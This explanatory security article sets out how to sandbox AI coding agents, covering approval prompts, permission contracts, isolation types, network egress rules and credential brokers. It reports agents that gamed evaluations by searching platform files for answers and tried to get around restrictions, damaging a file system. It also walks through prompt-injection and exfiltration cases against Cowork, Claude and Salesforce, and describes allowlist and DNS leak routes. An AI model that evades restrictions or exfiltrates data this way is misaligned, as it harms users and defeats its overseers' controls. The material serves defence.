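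According to Pillar Security, a founding contributor that sells protection for agents, the standard also records every agent decision in structured formats that security teams' monitoring tools already use.

The specification and its tools are open source, according to the launch notice on Business Wire. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the standard as a donation, and said the standard extends the project's guidance towards enforcement while agents run. Michael Bargury, one of the standard's creators, argues in the launch notice that governance can't rely on "soft guardrails or wishful system prompts".

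An operator who adopts the standard still has to decide on a policy. A hook covers only what passes through it, so the operating system has to limit what the shop's tests do once they are running. A checklist should give the standard's full name, because Microsoft has released a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and much the same purpose.

### Human approval as a control

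Some decisions need a person, such as whether the shop's test is wrong. An early version of this idea is the "prescript" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Following the rule creates an opportunity for human judgement, which discourages abuse. How much judgement people exercise depends on what they see and how often they see it.

A coding agent typically shows a command and asks whether to run it. The reviewer has to work out what the command will do, which may not be clear from the text. For example, a request to run the shop's tests looks the same whatever the agent has put in the code. A more useful prompt would state the command's effect in plain words, including which files will change and whether the effect is reversible. Anthropic considers reviewing commands workable for its coding agent because the typical user is a developer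 who can read shell commands. It didn't expect that of the office workers who use Cowork, so it built the first version of Cowork with a fixed boundary that no component could grant exceptions to.

Repetition is the bigger problem. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of prompts, and later gave a figure of 97%. High approval doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers let most of them through. According to Hyrax, a website that reported on the results, testers blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

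Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read plans and are willing to say no. Users see a plan once, when they are thinking about the task, while prompts to approve commands can interrupt them dozens of times in an afternoon.

Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step. Anthropic found that they let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more often. This approach makes sense, but it depends on someone noticing trouble in time, and some actions cause damage too quickly for anyone to stop them.

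The obvious remedy is to ask less often. A sandboxed agent can act freely inside the sandbox and has to ask only when it needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight. The figure only counts prompts, so it can't show whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

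An automated checker can also handle some approvals, but it may let some risky actions through, so Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

NVIDIA advises against remembering each answer to cut the number of prompts further. If the system remembers that a user allowed a legitimate change to a start-up file, it will also allow a malicious change next week. The requirement would be: "An approval covers only the action shown to the reviewer, and the same action needs a new approval next time." On its own, this rule produces more prompts and so more of the habitual consent it is meant to prevent. It works only if exceptions are rare, so the operator has to settle routine permissions beforehand.

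### Granting permissions and taking them back

Setting permissions in advance has drawbacks. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Critics argue more broadly that tight permissions stop agents from doing useful work, and that frustrated users then turn the controls off. This concern is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which include ease of use.

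The usual approach is to start with narrow permissions and add more as the task requires. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this approach and also examined what happens when a permission outlives the step that needed it. The study's program, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. For each task, it follows a written contract that lists the starting permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, the events that end them, and the actions it must always refuse.

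In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional time limit to a program, and the change affects two files.

1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract rules them out, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the second source file. The contract allows this on request, and PORTICO issues a temporary pass, which the agent uses to read and edit the file.
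4. The tests pass and PORTICO cancels the pass.
5. The agent tries to use the old pass again, and PORTICO refuses.

PORTICO extends or ends a permission only in response to a trusted event, such as a test result from a process that PORTICO itself started or approval from an authenticated person. The model can't do either by outputting a message that it has finished a step.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model. One set had 37 constructed tasks, each run five times, and many needed more than the starting permissions. With a fixed allowlist that was broad from the start, the agent completed 97% of runs. With only the narrow starting permissions, it completed 21%, which supports the critics' complaint. When it could request more permissions, it completed 87%. The agent stayed within the contract in only 92% of runs with the broad allowlist, but in every run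 with the other two arrangements.

Another set had 17 scenarios with tempting resources that the contract forbade. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with the fixed allowlist and in 86% with an ordinary sandbox, but never under PORTICO. The same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so this result shows only that PORTICO enforced the contract. It doesn't show whether anyone can write good contracts for everyday work.

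To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from how the two systems work. The more informative result is that both systems completed all ten runs, so withdrawing permissions did not reduce the work completed in those runs.

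In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse a permission after the step it was granted for had ended. All six unauthorised actions, including file changes and network connections, went ahead when the permission was left in place, but none did when it was withdrawn.

The results on real software were more mixed. On 14 tasks in well-known open-source projects, every arrangement completed every task without a forbidden action, so those runs showed only that the method works on real code. In a supplementary set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that kept permissions for the whole task completed all 42. PORTICO's incomplete runs were due to contracts that withdrew a permission too early or had no trusted way to restore one, and to models that didn't request it again.

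The study didn't measure how long people take to write or review a contract, which is what the "high-maintenance" complaint is about. Ready-made templates for common tasks would help. Showing users the contract as part of the agent's plan might also help, since they seem to read plans with some care. They could approve the whole contract once, and the software could then grant and withdraw each item without interrupting them.

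For the shop, the contract should cover the case where the repaired discount code passes its tests but the developer then finds that it breaks the checkout page. By then the agent has lost permission to edit the pricing module. The developer's new request should count as a trusted event that restores this permission. Otherwise, the agent will be able to see the fault but not fix it.

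## How strongly should the code be isolated?

The shop's agent may only edit the pricing module and run the tests, but those limits hold only while the software that enforces them works. The stronger the isolation, the more has to go wrong before code can ignore its permissions. Sandboxes differ mainly in what the code inside them shares with the host. The most important shared component is the kernel, because every program on the machine depends on it.

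### What the code shares with the host

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, groups sandboxes by whether the boundary lies inside a programming language's runtime (the software that runs a program), in the host's kernel, or around a separate kernel that serves only the sandbox.

The simplest boundary inside a language is a restricted interpreter. An interpreter is a program that reads and runs a script, and a harness can use one that lacks the functions for opening files or starting programs. The script still runs in the same process as the interpreter, so one dangerous function left in by mistake, or one flaw in the interpreter, can give the script access to everything that process can access. Many useful packages won't run because they include machine code that the interpreter doesn't control.

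WebAssembly runtimes isolate the code more thoroughly. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from many programming languages. As *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains, a WebAssembly program works in a single block of memory and can't access anything outside it. To read a file, it has to call a function provided by the runtime, and only the functions that the operator has enabled are available. The isolation fails if the runtime has a flaw or if one of those functions does more than the operator intended.

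*Type-Checked Compliance* overstates this isolation by calling it "bulletproof", because the runtime is ordinary software and can have bugs. Compatibility is a bigger problem for coding agents. Shells, package installers and test suites are written to start other programs on a full operating system, so someone would have to rebuild or replace most of them.

Code in a process sandbox or container still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. Before starting a program, a process sandbox has the kernel block its access to certain files, connections and system calls. A container also gives the program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, so it seems to have the machine to itself. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Khan, 2026) found that creating these views took only 8 to 10 milliseconds, less than 1.5% of the time Docker needed to start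 a container.

The weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, points out that a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape a container. Agents can also trigger kernel flaws by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports two crashes on the platform where the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent crashed the kernel by triggering a bug while searching for a piece of text in every file it could see. Another also crashed the kernel when it ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to a separate test machine.

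When a kernel crashes, every container that uses it stops. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines so that a crash takes down one virtual machine and not the physical server.

A user-space kernel puts another program between the code and the host's kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor. When a program in gVisor asks to read a file, the request goes to gVisor's own version of that function (Bogomolov, *Releasing Systrap*, 2023). Each container gets its own copy of the user-space kernel, and a separate helper program handles its files, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026). To escape, code would generally have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor relies on. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor below full virtualization because of that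 reliance.

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. A microVM simulates only a few devices, so it starts quickly and gives an attacker less to attack. Code that takes complete control of the kernel inside is still in the sandbox. To reach the host, it has to break the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the microVM. Prasakis notes that Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses Firecracker to give every job its own virtual machine.

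In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) measured how much programs still share under some of these arrangements. They ran two copies of the same program and counted the locks in the host's kernel that both used, since a kernel uses locks to make programs take turns with its data structures. On average, two copies of a video-conversion program shared 15 locks in containers, 8 under gVisor and about 4 in Firecracker microVMs.

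The order wasn't the same for every program. In a test that repeatedly requested small amounts of memory, microVMs shared more locks than containers did. A shared lock also shows only that one program might slow another down or interfere with it, not that it could break out. The study didn't measure side channels, which leak information through things like timing or shared hardware, and all the arrangements it compared share the physical hardware.

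The kinds of isolation compare as follows:

| Kind | What must fail | Start-up time and overhead | Software it can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The interpreter, or the choice of functions to remove | Little, because no new environment starts | Other languages, and packages that include machine code |
| WebAssembly runtime | The runtime, or a function that the operator gives the code | Near-native speed is a design aim | Programs that nobody has converted, and most programs that start others |
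| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, or the rules it enforces | Wang and Zheng measured about 5 ms of extra start-up time | Software for another operating system, or that needs permissions the sandbox withholds |
| Container | The host's kernel, or the container's settings | Khan measured a start-up time of 568 ms from a solid-state drive and 1,157 ms from a hard disk | Software for another operating system, or that needs its own kernel |
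| User-space kernel | The user-space kernel, then the host's kernel | Wang and Zheng estimate roughly 200 ms to start | Programs that depend on system calls it lacks or handles differently |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor | *Tracekit Box* puts start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds | Software for another operating system, and some graphics software |

These times come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little. Start-up time also depends on the host. On a Mac, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, and Khan found that this extra layer made start-up take 2.69 times as long as on native Linux. The virtual machine also adds protection, because code that escapes the container is still inside it.

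The table isn't a strict ranking either. MicroVMs isolate code more strongly than containers, but Prasakis argues that a process sandbox, such as the one in macOS, is harder to compare because the answer depends on which attacks the operator is concerned about.

Up-to-date figures for gVisor's running speed are hard to find. In a report on its use at the payments company Ant, gVisor (2021) found that intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call. The project released a faster interception method in 2023. Junior (2026) asked in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* why a disk test didn't match the published results, and Zach Koopmans replied for the project that the performance guide was about six years old and needed updating. gVisor's *Production guide* is probably still right that programs that use the disk or network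 heavily slow down, while those that mostly calculate barely do. A package installer could therefore slow down more than the chart script, which should lose little speed.

Compatibility is a more serious concern for coding agents. Anjali and Swift couldn't run a file-system benchmark under a 2023 release of gVisor, or set up two of the larger workloads they had planned. The gVisor project has described checking tens of thousands of cases, including software-engineering tasks, for failures. The causes it lists include missing system files and small differences from Linux's behavior. An operator should run typical tasks under gVisor before adopting it, because an agent may mistake a compatibility failure for a bug in the user's code.

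The main drawback of microVMs is their memory use. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server without trouble, though Huang and colleagues say these aren't hard limits. MicroVMs use more memory partly because each one keeps its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. In a test, letting microVMs share a single copy cut peak memory use on the host by 40%.

That saving brings back some of the sharing that the microVMs removed. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studies how loaded files can leak information between containers and between virtual machines when they share storage. DeepSeek shares only standard files that the code can't change, so a leak would presumably reveal which of those files a neighbour had used, not private documents. An operator who serves competing companies might still prefer to pay for the extra memory.

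### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed their process sandbox, Sandlock, for a developer's machine where an agent runs many short commands. It doesn't need administrator rights or a prepared system image.

Sandlock handles rules differently depending on whether they can be decided before the program starts. It passes those that can, such as which folders the program may read, to the Linux kernel through Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters system calls.

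Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. In these cases the kernel pauses the request and sends it to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so the untrusted program can't change the address after the check. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it denies the request. It also won't start on versions of Linux that lack the features it needs.

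Sandlock can hold back a program's file changes until the harness previews them and either keeps or discards them. It can't do this for network traffic, which can't be recalled once sent.

An operator can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read a private file without network access, then pass its results to a second stage that has network access but can't open the file. Sandlock enforces these permissions but doesn't check what passes between the stages, so an attacker who takes over the first stage can put anything in the results.

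Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core processor. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. If an agent ran 50 such commands, each in a new sandbox, they would take about 0.3 seconds in total with Sandlock and 13 seconds with Docker. An operator who keeps one Docker container open for the whole session waits for it to start only once, so the difference may matter less in practice.

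Redis, a widely used database, ran at its normal speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of it in Docker. When the supervisor has to check network traffic, the round trip for a small message rises from 20 to 55 microseconds. In Docker it takes 19. The added delay is tiny next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, Node and two common tools for building and testing software ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

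There is less evidence about security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. These results show that Sandlock applies its rules, but not that it would withstand someone looking for a way around them. Wang and Zheng also developed Sandlock themselves, and the code appears under the name of Wang's employer, Multikernel Technologies.

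Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel flaws, side channels or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, according to its paper. For hostile code from many customers, the paper says "a microVM remains the right answer".

### Choosing by consequence

Operators can choose a type of isolation based on how likely a deliberate attack is and what the code could reach if the isolation failed.

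The likelihood of an escape attempt depends largely on who supplies the agent's inputs. When an agent works on a developer's own code without web access, the main risk is mistakes, and a process sandbox should contain nearly all of them. But a stranger's repository or a customer's spreadsheet may contain instructions from someone who wants the code to escape.

The damage from an escape depends on what else is on the machine. In the hosted chart tool, an escaped script might reach another customer's sandbox. An escape on a single-user laptop could do as much damage, because the home folder may contain keys to the company's servers. A plain container may be enough on a spare computer that holds only a copy of the repository, provided the network rules stop the code from reaching other systems.

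This reasoning leads to a requirement that leaves the choice of sandbox open: "If people outside the organisation can influence the code, and the same machine holds other customers' data or important credentials, a flaw in the kernel or language runtime that runs the code must not be enough to expose them."

An ordinary container on a shared host doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a WebAssembly runtime inside a process that has access to the data. gVisor and microVMs do, because the code would have to get through another layer. Podala Narasimha recommends both for generated code, though the paper reports no measurements of how well they resist attack. A separate physical machine also meets the requirement if it holds nothing worth protecting. The requirement covers what a failure would expose, and an operator can use it alongside the strength scale in the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy.

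An assessor can't test for undiscovered flaws, but they can start two sandboxes as different customers, check from the host which kernel or runtime serves each, and list everything else that depends on that kernel or runtime. The item fails if one customer's list includes the other's data or an important credential.

A service could meet the requirement without a virtual machine for every script by giving each customer one virtual machine and running all of that customer's scripts in containers inside it. A script that escaped its container would then expose only that customer's own work. This resembles DeepSeek's arrangement. Huang and colleagues say that keeping users apart limits the damage from kernel faults but reduces the number of sandboxes that fit on each server.

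On developers' own machines, the strongest form of isolation may not protect the most people. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The survey was informal and recruited mainly through professional contacts and university forums, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a process sandbox that comes with the agent and stays on is better than a microVM that the developer gives up on installing. If the laptop also holds valuable keys, moving them elsewhere may be easier than persuading its owner to use a stronger sandbox.

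### From clean start to deletion

Even strong isolation doesn't protect customers from each other if they use the same sandbox one after another. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users lets one session contaminate the next. Files, installed packages, saved logins and background programs can all build up. A leftover note can also contain a planted instruction, which the model then reads while working for someone else.

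The remedy is to start each session from a clean copy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes cloud coding agents that give every task its own copy of the file system for this reason.

The usual objection to clean copies is that they are slow to start. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a container with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to get ready on a machine that had no copy of the image. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15 of those seconds.

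A snapshot avoids most of this delay. It is a saved copy of a running sandbox, with packages already loaded into memory. Restoring one took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds, depending on the package. Readie keeps a set of small snapshots, picks the one that best suits the script, runs the script in a copy of it, then destroys the copy.

The snapshots have to be small because restoring one takes about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds for each megabyte. A 100-megabyte snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds, and a 2,000-megabyte snapshot takes more than six. A snapshot that covered everything would therefore be slow to restore, and the operator can't always tell what an agent will need. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent asked for new packages after its first step.

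A snapshot has to be clean because every copy includes everything in it. If an operator saves a snapshot that contains one customer's spreadsheet, every later customer gets that spreadsheet too. DeepSeek faces a similar problem because some of its agents build the environments in which others are trained and tested. It uses separate accounts for the two groups and deletes leftover data before saving an environment, to keep the answers to a task out of it.

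Agents in DeepSeek's sandboxes searched the platform's own files and logs for answers. After DeepSeek restricted access to these, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. No customer was involved, but agents could presumably find a forgotten credential just as easily.

It is sensible to destroy a sandbox at the end of a user's session, with a time limit for sessions that nobody ends. Destroying it after every command would be too strict for most agents, because a test run, for example, needs the packages that an earlier command installed. At DeepSeek, half of the containers last more than 17 minutes and half of the microVMs last more than 15. The longest-lived 1% of each last over three hours.

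DeepSeek also has a faster option for short, independent scripts. It runs them in existing containers and cleans up as best it can afterwards. That may be acceptable when all the scripts belong to one company, but it isn't when they belong to customers who don't trust each other.

A suitable requirement would be: "Each user's session starts from a copy that no earlier session has changed. When the session ends, the system deletes everything the code could write to, apart from the outputs the user asked for." To test it, an assessor can leave a marker file and a running program in one session, end it, and look for both in a new session under another account. The test should include paused sessions, because memory saved to disk during a pause can contain any password the code was using. DeepSeek pauses microVMs this way.

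### Files that leave the sandbox

Outputs are the only thing that must be kept after a run, so they can carry a problem out of the sandbox. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, researchers from Pillar Security presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. In these cases, trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with a restricted agent in ways that defeated the intended boundary. Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, concludes in SC Media that the boundary must include "every system that can receive, trust, or act on the agent's output". The reasoning is sound, although Pillar has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

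Programs outside the sandbox automatically process other files besides configuration files. In the shop example, the developer's editor may scan the project as soon as a file changes, and a build server may run the tests when the developer shares the repair. The build server may also hold credentials that the developer doesn't have.

Stronger isolation doesn't solve this problem. Users normally share the project folder with the sandbox so the agent can work on it, and Prasakis limits SideKernel's protection of host files to those the user hasn't shared. Any harmful file the agent saves in a shared folder is immediately on the host, whether the agent runs in a process sandbox or a microVM.

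Keeping the outputs separate until the harness has checked them is safer. For the chart, the harness can collect one image of the expected type and size and delete everything else. For the shop, the agent can work on a copy of the repository, and the harness can show the developer a list of changes before applying them. Sandlock's preview of file changes could serve the same purpose. A list of changed files doesn't show whether the new code is good, but it does show when a repair to one pricing module has also altered the build settings.

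Isolation also depends on how many channels connect the sandbox to the host. *Tracekit Box* uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host choose which channels the sandbox gets. The chart tool needs one channel to receive the spreadsheet and script and another to return the image. A shared folder is more convenient, but any program with access to it may become part of the security boundary.

The checklist item could read: "No program outside the sandbox opens, interprets or runs a file from it until the harness has confirmed that the file is an expected output." To test this, an assessor can have a script leave an extra, harmless file beside the chart and check the host's file access logs to see what opens it. Backup software and virus scanners will probably show up. The operator then has to decide whether to keep each one away from the holding area or accept it as part of the boundary and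 keep it up to date.

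## Which networks and credentials should the code reach?

Strong isolation protects the host but not the data the operator puts inside the sandbox. The chart script has to read the customer's spreadsheet. If it also has an open internet connection, it can send the spreadsheet to a stranger without trying to escape the sandbox.

A model can't be relied on to refuse harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to start the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also asked the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Little about the request looked suspicious, because it came from the agent's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which files the agent could read could have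 stopped the credentials from being sent.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that makes this kind of theft easy when the instructions come from an attacker:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward

A connected chart tool combines private sales figures, a spreadsheet in which the supplier may have planted an instruction, and a script that can contact a server. The model receives any planted text together with the user's request, and models can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide whether to obey it.

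Removing any one of the three stops the theft. Willison considers outward communication the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful, and a chart tool that already has its spreadsheet works just as well without it. Restricting communication also protects against accidental leaks by a buggy script or an overreaching agent, which can happen even when untrusted content is kept out.

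Willison distrusts products that instead try to detect planted instructions. He calls 95% detection a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic has since published better numbers. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models with the automated checker on.

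That is a good result and a strong reason to use the checker, but 72 scenarios are too few to give much support for leaving the connection open. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), a test with no failures in 72 scenarios can't rule out a failure rate of about 4%, and real attackers will look for the cases that fail.

In June 2026, OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests. Willison likes it because its rules are fixed and no model has to apply them. The mode doesn't stop a planted instruction from changing the answer, so a chart could still be wrong even though the figures behind it stay private. OpenAI's head of security says the mode isn't for everyone because it removes some functions.

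### Building the network rules

The sandbox should start with no network access. NVIDIA makes control of egress (traffic that leaves the sandbox) mandatory for coding agents because it blocks both data theft and remote control by an attacker. If the code needs some access, the operator can add one route through a proxy, a program that forwards the code's requests. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container with no network that can reach the outside only through a local channel to a proxy on the host. A microVM can use a similar channel.

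A common shortcut is to leave the network connected and configure programs to use the proxy through a setting. Some programs ignore that setting, as does the standard Node.js function for web requests by default. This shortcut is a control of strength 1 on the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's scale. In the container with no network, a program that ignores the proxy fails to connect.

The proxy then needs an allowlist. The agent that repairs the online shop might need only the service that supplies its libraries. *V6. Agents and Plugins*, a set of draft security requirements, likewise permits traffic only to the services a task requires. For other destinations, NVIDIA suggests asking the user each time, much as it does for files, unless an organisation-wide block applies. The allowlist has to cover ordinary needs to keep those questions rare.

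Next, the operator has to decide whether the proxy should decrypt traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the name of the site but not what the program sends there. Anthropic warns that its sandbox relies by default on the name the program supplies, so code may be able to reach sites outside the list. A stricter proxy decrypts and checks each request, then encrypts it again and forwards it, so it can allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads to it. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate, which takes some effort to set up. For that reason, Wang and Zheng leave decryption off by default in Sandlock, so encrypted traffic gets only an address check.

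DNS lookups need their own rule. Before a program connects to a site, it normally queries a DNS server for the site's IP address. This query leaves the sandbox, and the name in it can carry data. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted DNS servers. But a trusted server normally forwards queries it can't answer, so data can still get out. It is safer to block all lookups from the code and have the proxy look up the names on the allowlist.

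The address for a domain name can also change between the check and the connection. Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run. This means it can't support a rule such as "any site under example.com", and a long run would presumably lose contact with a service whose address changed.

Finally, the proxy has to block requests to internal addresses. Company networks often contain services that accept any request from inside the network. Cloud providers also give virtual machines a metadata address, where a program can get details of the machine and, in many setups, temporary credentials to the cloud account. *V6. Agents and Plugins* calls for firewall rules that block access to unrelated internal services.

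An allowlist of domain names doesn't guarantee that code can't reach internal services, because the owner of a domain can point it at any address, including an internal one. The proxy may make this worse if it runs on the company network, where it can reach services that the sandbox can't. It should check the IP address after every lookup and every redirect, and refuse internal addresses unless a rule names that service.

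### What an allowed address can carry out

Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, had a network allowlist that included the company's own API (the interface through which programs use its models), since the product can't work without it. A researcher showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the allowlist failed to stop the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

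Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant". The code may be able to do whatever the approved service lets its users do. The company fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that accepts only requests made with the session's own token, so the code can no longer act for someone else's account. A site that hosts source code raises the same problem for the online shop, because an agent that can download a library from it might also be able to publish the shop's code there.

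Other allowlists have failed because nobody had checked what was on them. Willison describes a Google coding tool whose default list included a site for receiving and displaying other people's requests. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers bought the domain and, in a demonstration, used it to receive customers' sales data. An operator should read a product's default list before accepting it and give every entry an owner and a review date.

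A request that only reads a page can still leak information through the choice of address. Anthropic's chat assistant was meant to open only addresses from the user or from search results, but an exception let it follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then removed the exception. A rule that allows reading and forbids sending is worth having, but data can still leak through the requests it allows.

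Data can also leak later, from outside the sandbox. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could send data to an outside site. Network rules for the agent's sandbox wouldn't cover the user's mail program, so messages the agent sends need the same checks as its other outputs.

### Splitting a task into stages

A single step often needs private data, untrusted content and a network connection, so limits on one sandbox can't always keep the three apart. Splitting the work into stages with separate permissions can separate them if the stage exposed to untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. Wang and Zheng built such stages into Sandlock.

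Suppose the chart has to convert foreign sales into pounds at current exchange rates. The operator could divide the task like this:

1. One sandbox can connect to a single exchange-rate service. It downloads a standard table of rates and has no access to the spreadsheet.
2. Another sandbox has no network. It reads the spreadsheet and the table, and draws the chart.
3. The harness collects the image and checks it.

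An instruction hidden in the spreadsheet might spoil the chart, but the code that processes the spreadsheet has no network connection for sending data out. Fetching the rates first matters because, if the spreadsheet stage ran first and chose which rates to request, those requests could leak information from the spreadsheet.

The two stages also need separate models. If the same model reads text from the spreadsheet and then writes the script for the connected stage, an instruction planted in the spreadsheet can influence the script and bypass the separation. Wang and Zheng refer to designs that keep the model exposed to untrusted content separate from the one that controls sensitive actions. Sandlock can enforce such a split, but it can't check whether the operator divided the task sensibly.

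The same approach suits a coding task that needs the network to install packages but not to run its tests. Sandlock can withdraw network access partway through a run when it detects that the tests have started, but its developers warn that code can disguise which program it is running. It is simpler for the harness to end the installation stage and start a separate test stage. The installation stage should hold as little private data as possible, because a downloaded package may contain hostile code.

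Some tasks are hard to divide. For example, an agent that answers a customer's email from their account records has to read untrusted text, use private data and send a message. The operator can allow replies only to the address on the account and have a person read each one before it goes out. The address restriction limits who can receive the data, but the reviewer still has to notice if a reply contains too much of it.

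These controls lead to six requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Code has no network access unless a rule for the current stage grants it | Start a sandbox with an empty allowlist and try to reach test servers on the internet and the internal network. Every attempt fails |
| All permitted traffic passes through a check outside the sandbox, and the code can't go around it | Run a program that ignores proxy settings and connect directly to an allowed site. The connection fails |
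| Each rule limits the operation and the account as well as the destination | Send an allowed service a request that uses a second test account. The proxy refuses it |
| Code can't send name lookups for anything outside the allowlist | Look up a new name under a domain whose name server the tester runs. The server's log shows no question |
| Code can't reach the host, a metadata address or an internal service unless a rule names it | Add a test domain to the allowlist and point it at an internal test server. The proxy refuses the connection |
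| No stage combines private data, untrusted content and a connection | Put one marker in the private data and another in the untrusted content, then search everything that each connected stage can read. No search finds both |

Open Security Architecture warns that agents behave differently on every run, so pass/fail tests alone can't validate them. The tests in the table mostly avoid this problem because a fixed script can run them without a model. They check what the sandbox permits, which shouldn't vary from run to run.

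### How credentials get into the sandbox

A stolen credential can do damage long after the sandbox is gone, and many credentials enter the sandbox by accident. Developers often store keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a new process usually inherits from the program that started it. If a harness starts a script from a developer's terminal without clearing these variables, the script receives every key stored in them, including keys for unrelated projects.

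Code can also find credentials in files. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a project can expose them, and advises leaving out files such as settings files and those that hold cloud keys or saved passwords for code-hosting sites. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in terminal start-up files, project settings and configuration files that every account on the machine could read.

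Credentials also leak through logs and error messages. For example, the error from a failed database connection may include the full connection address with the password in it. The harness logs the error and returns it to the model, which may repeat it to the user or put it in the next script. Filters can remove known keys from output, but Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) note in *CapSeal* that a model can transform or paraphrase a credential as well as copy it. A filter that searches for the exact text would miss the altered version.

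NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with an empty set of credentials and adding only those the task requires. The chart tool's set can stay empty. Many products don't yet work this way. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling and protecting secrets.

### Letting code use a key it can't read

If the code does need to use a protected service, a credential broker can hold the key for it. A broker is a trusted program outside the sandbox that makes authorised requests on the code's behalf. Suppose the chart script gets its figures from the company's sales service instead of a spreadsheet. With a broker like CapSeal, the request would go through these steps:

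1. The broker grants the session a narrow permission, such as reading monthly totals from one address, at most 20 times in the next ten minutes.
2. The script sends a request without a key, through the only channel out of the sandbox.
3. The broker identifies the session from the channel, with the operating system's help. It doesn't rely on a name that the script supplies.
4. It checks the permission's expiry time and remaining uses, then the destination, the type of request and the format of any data the script is sending. It also refuses a request that contains a key of the script's own, which is much like the check that Anthropic added to Cowork.
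5. If everything is in order, the broker adds the real key and sends the request.
6. It removes any credentials from the reply, passes the rest to the script and records the decision.

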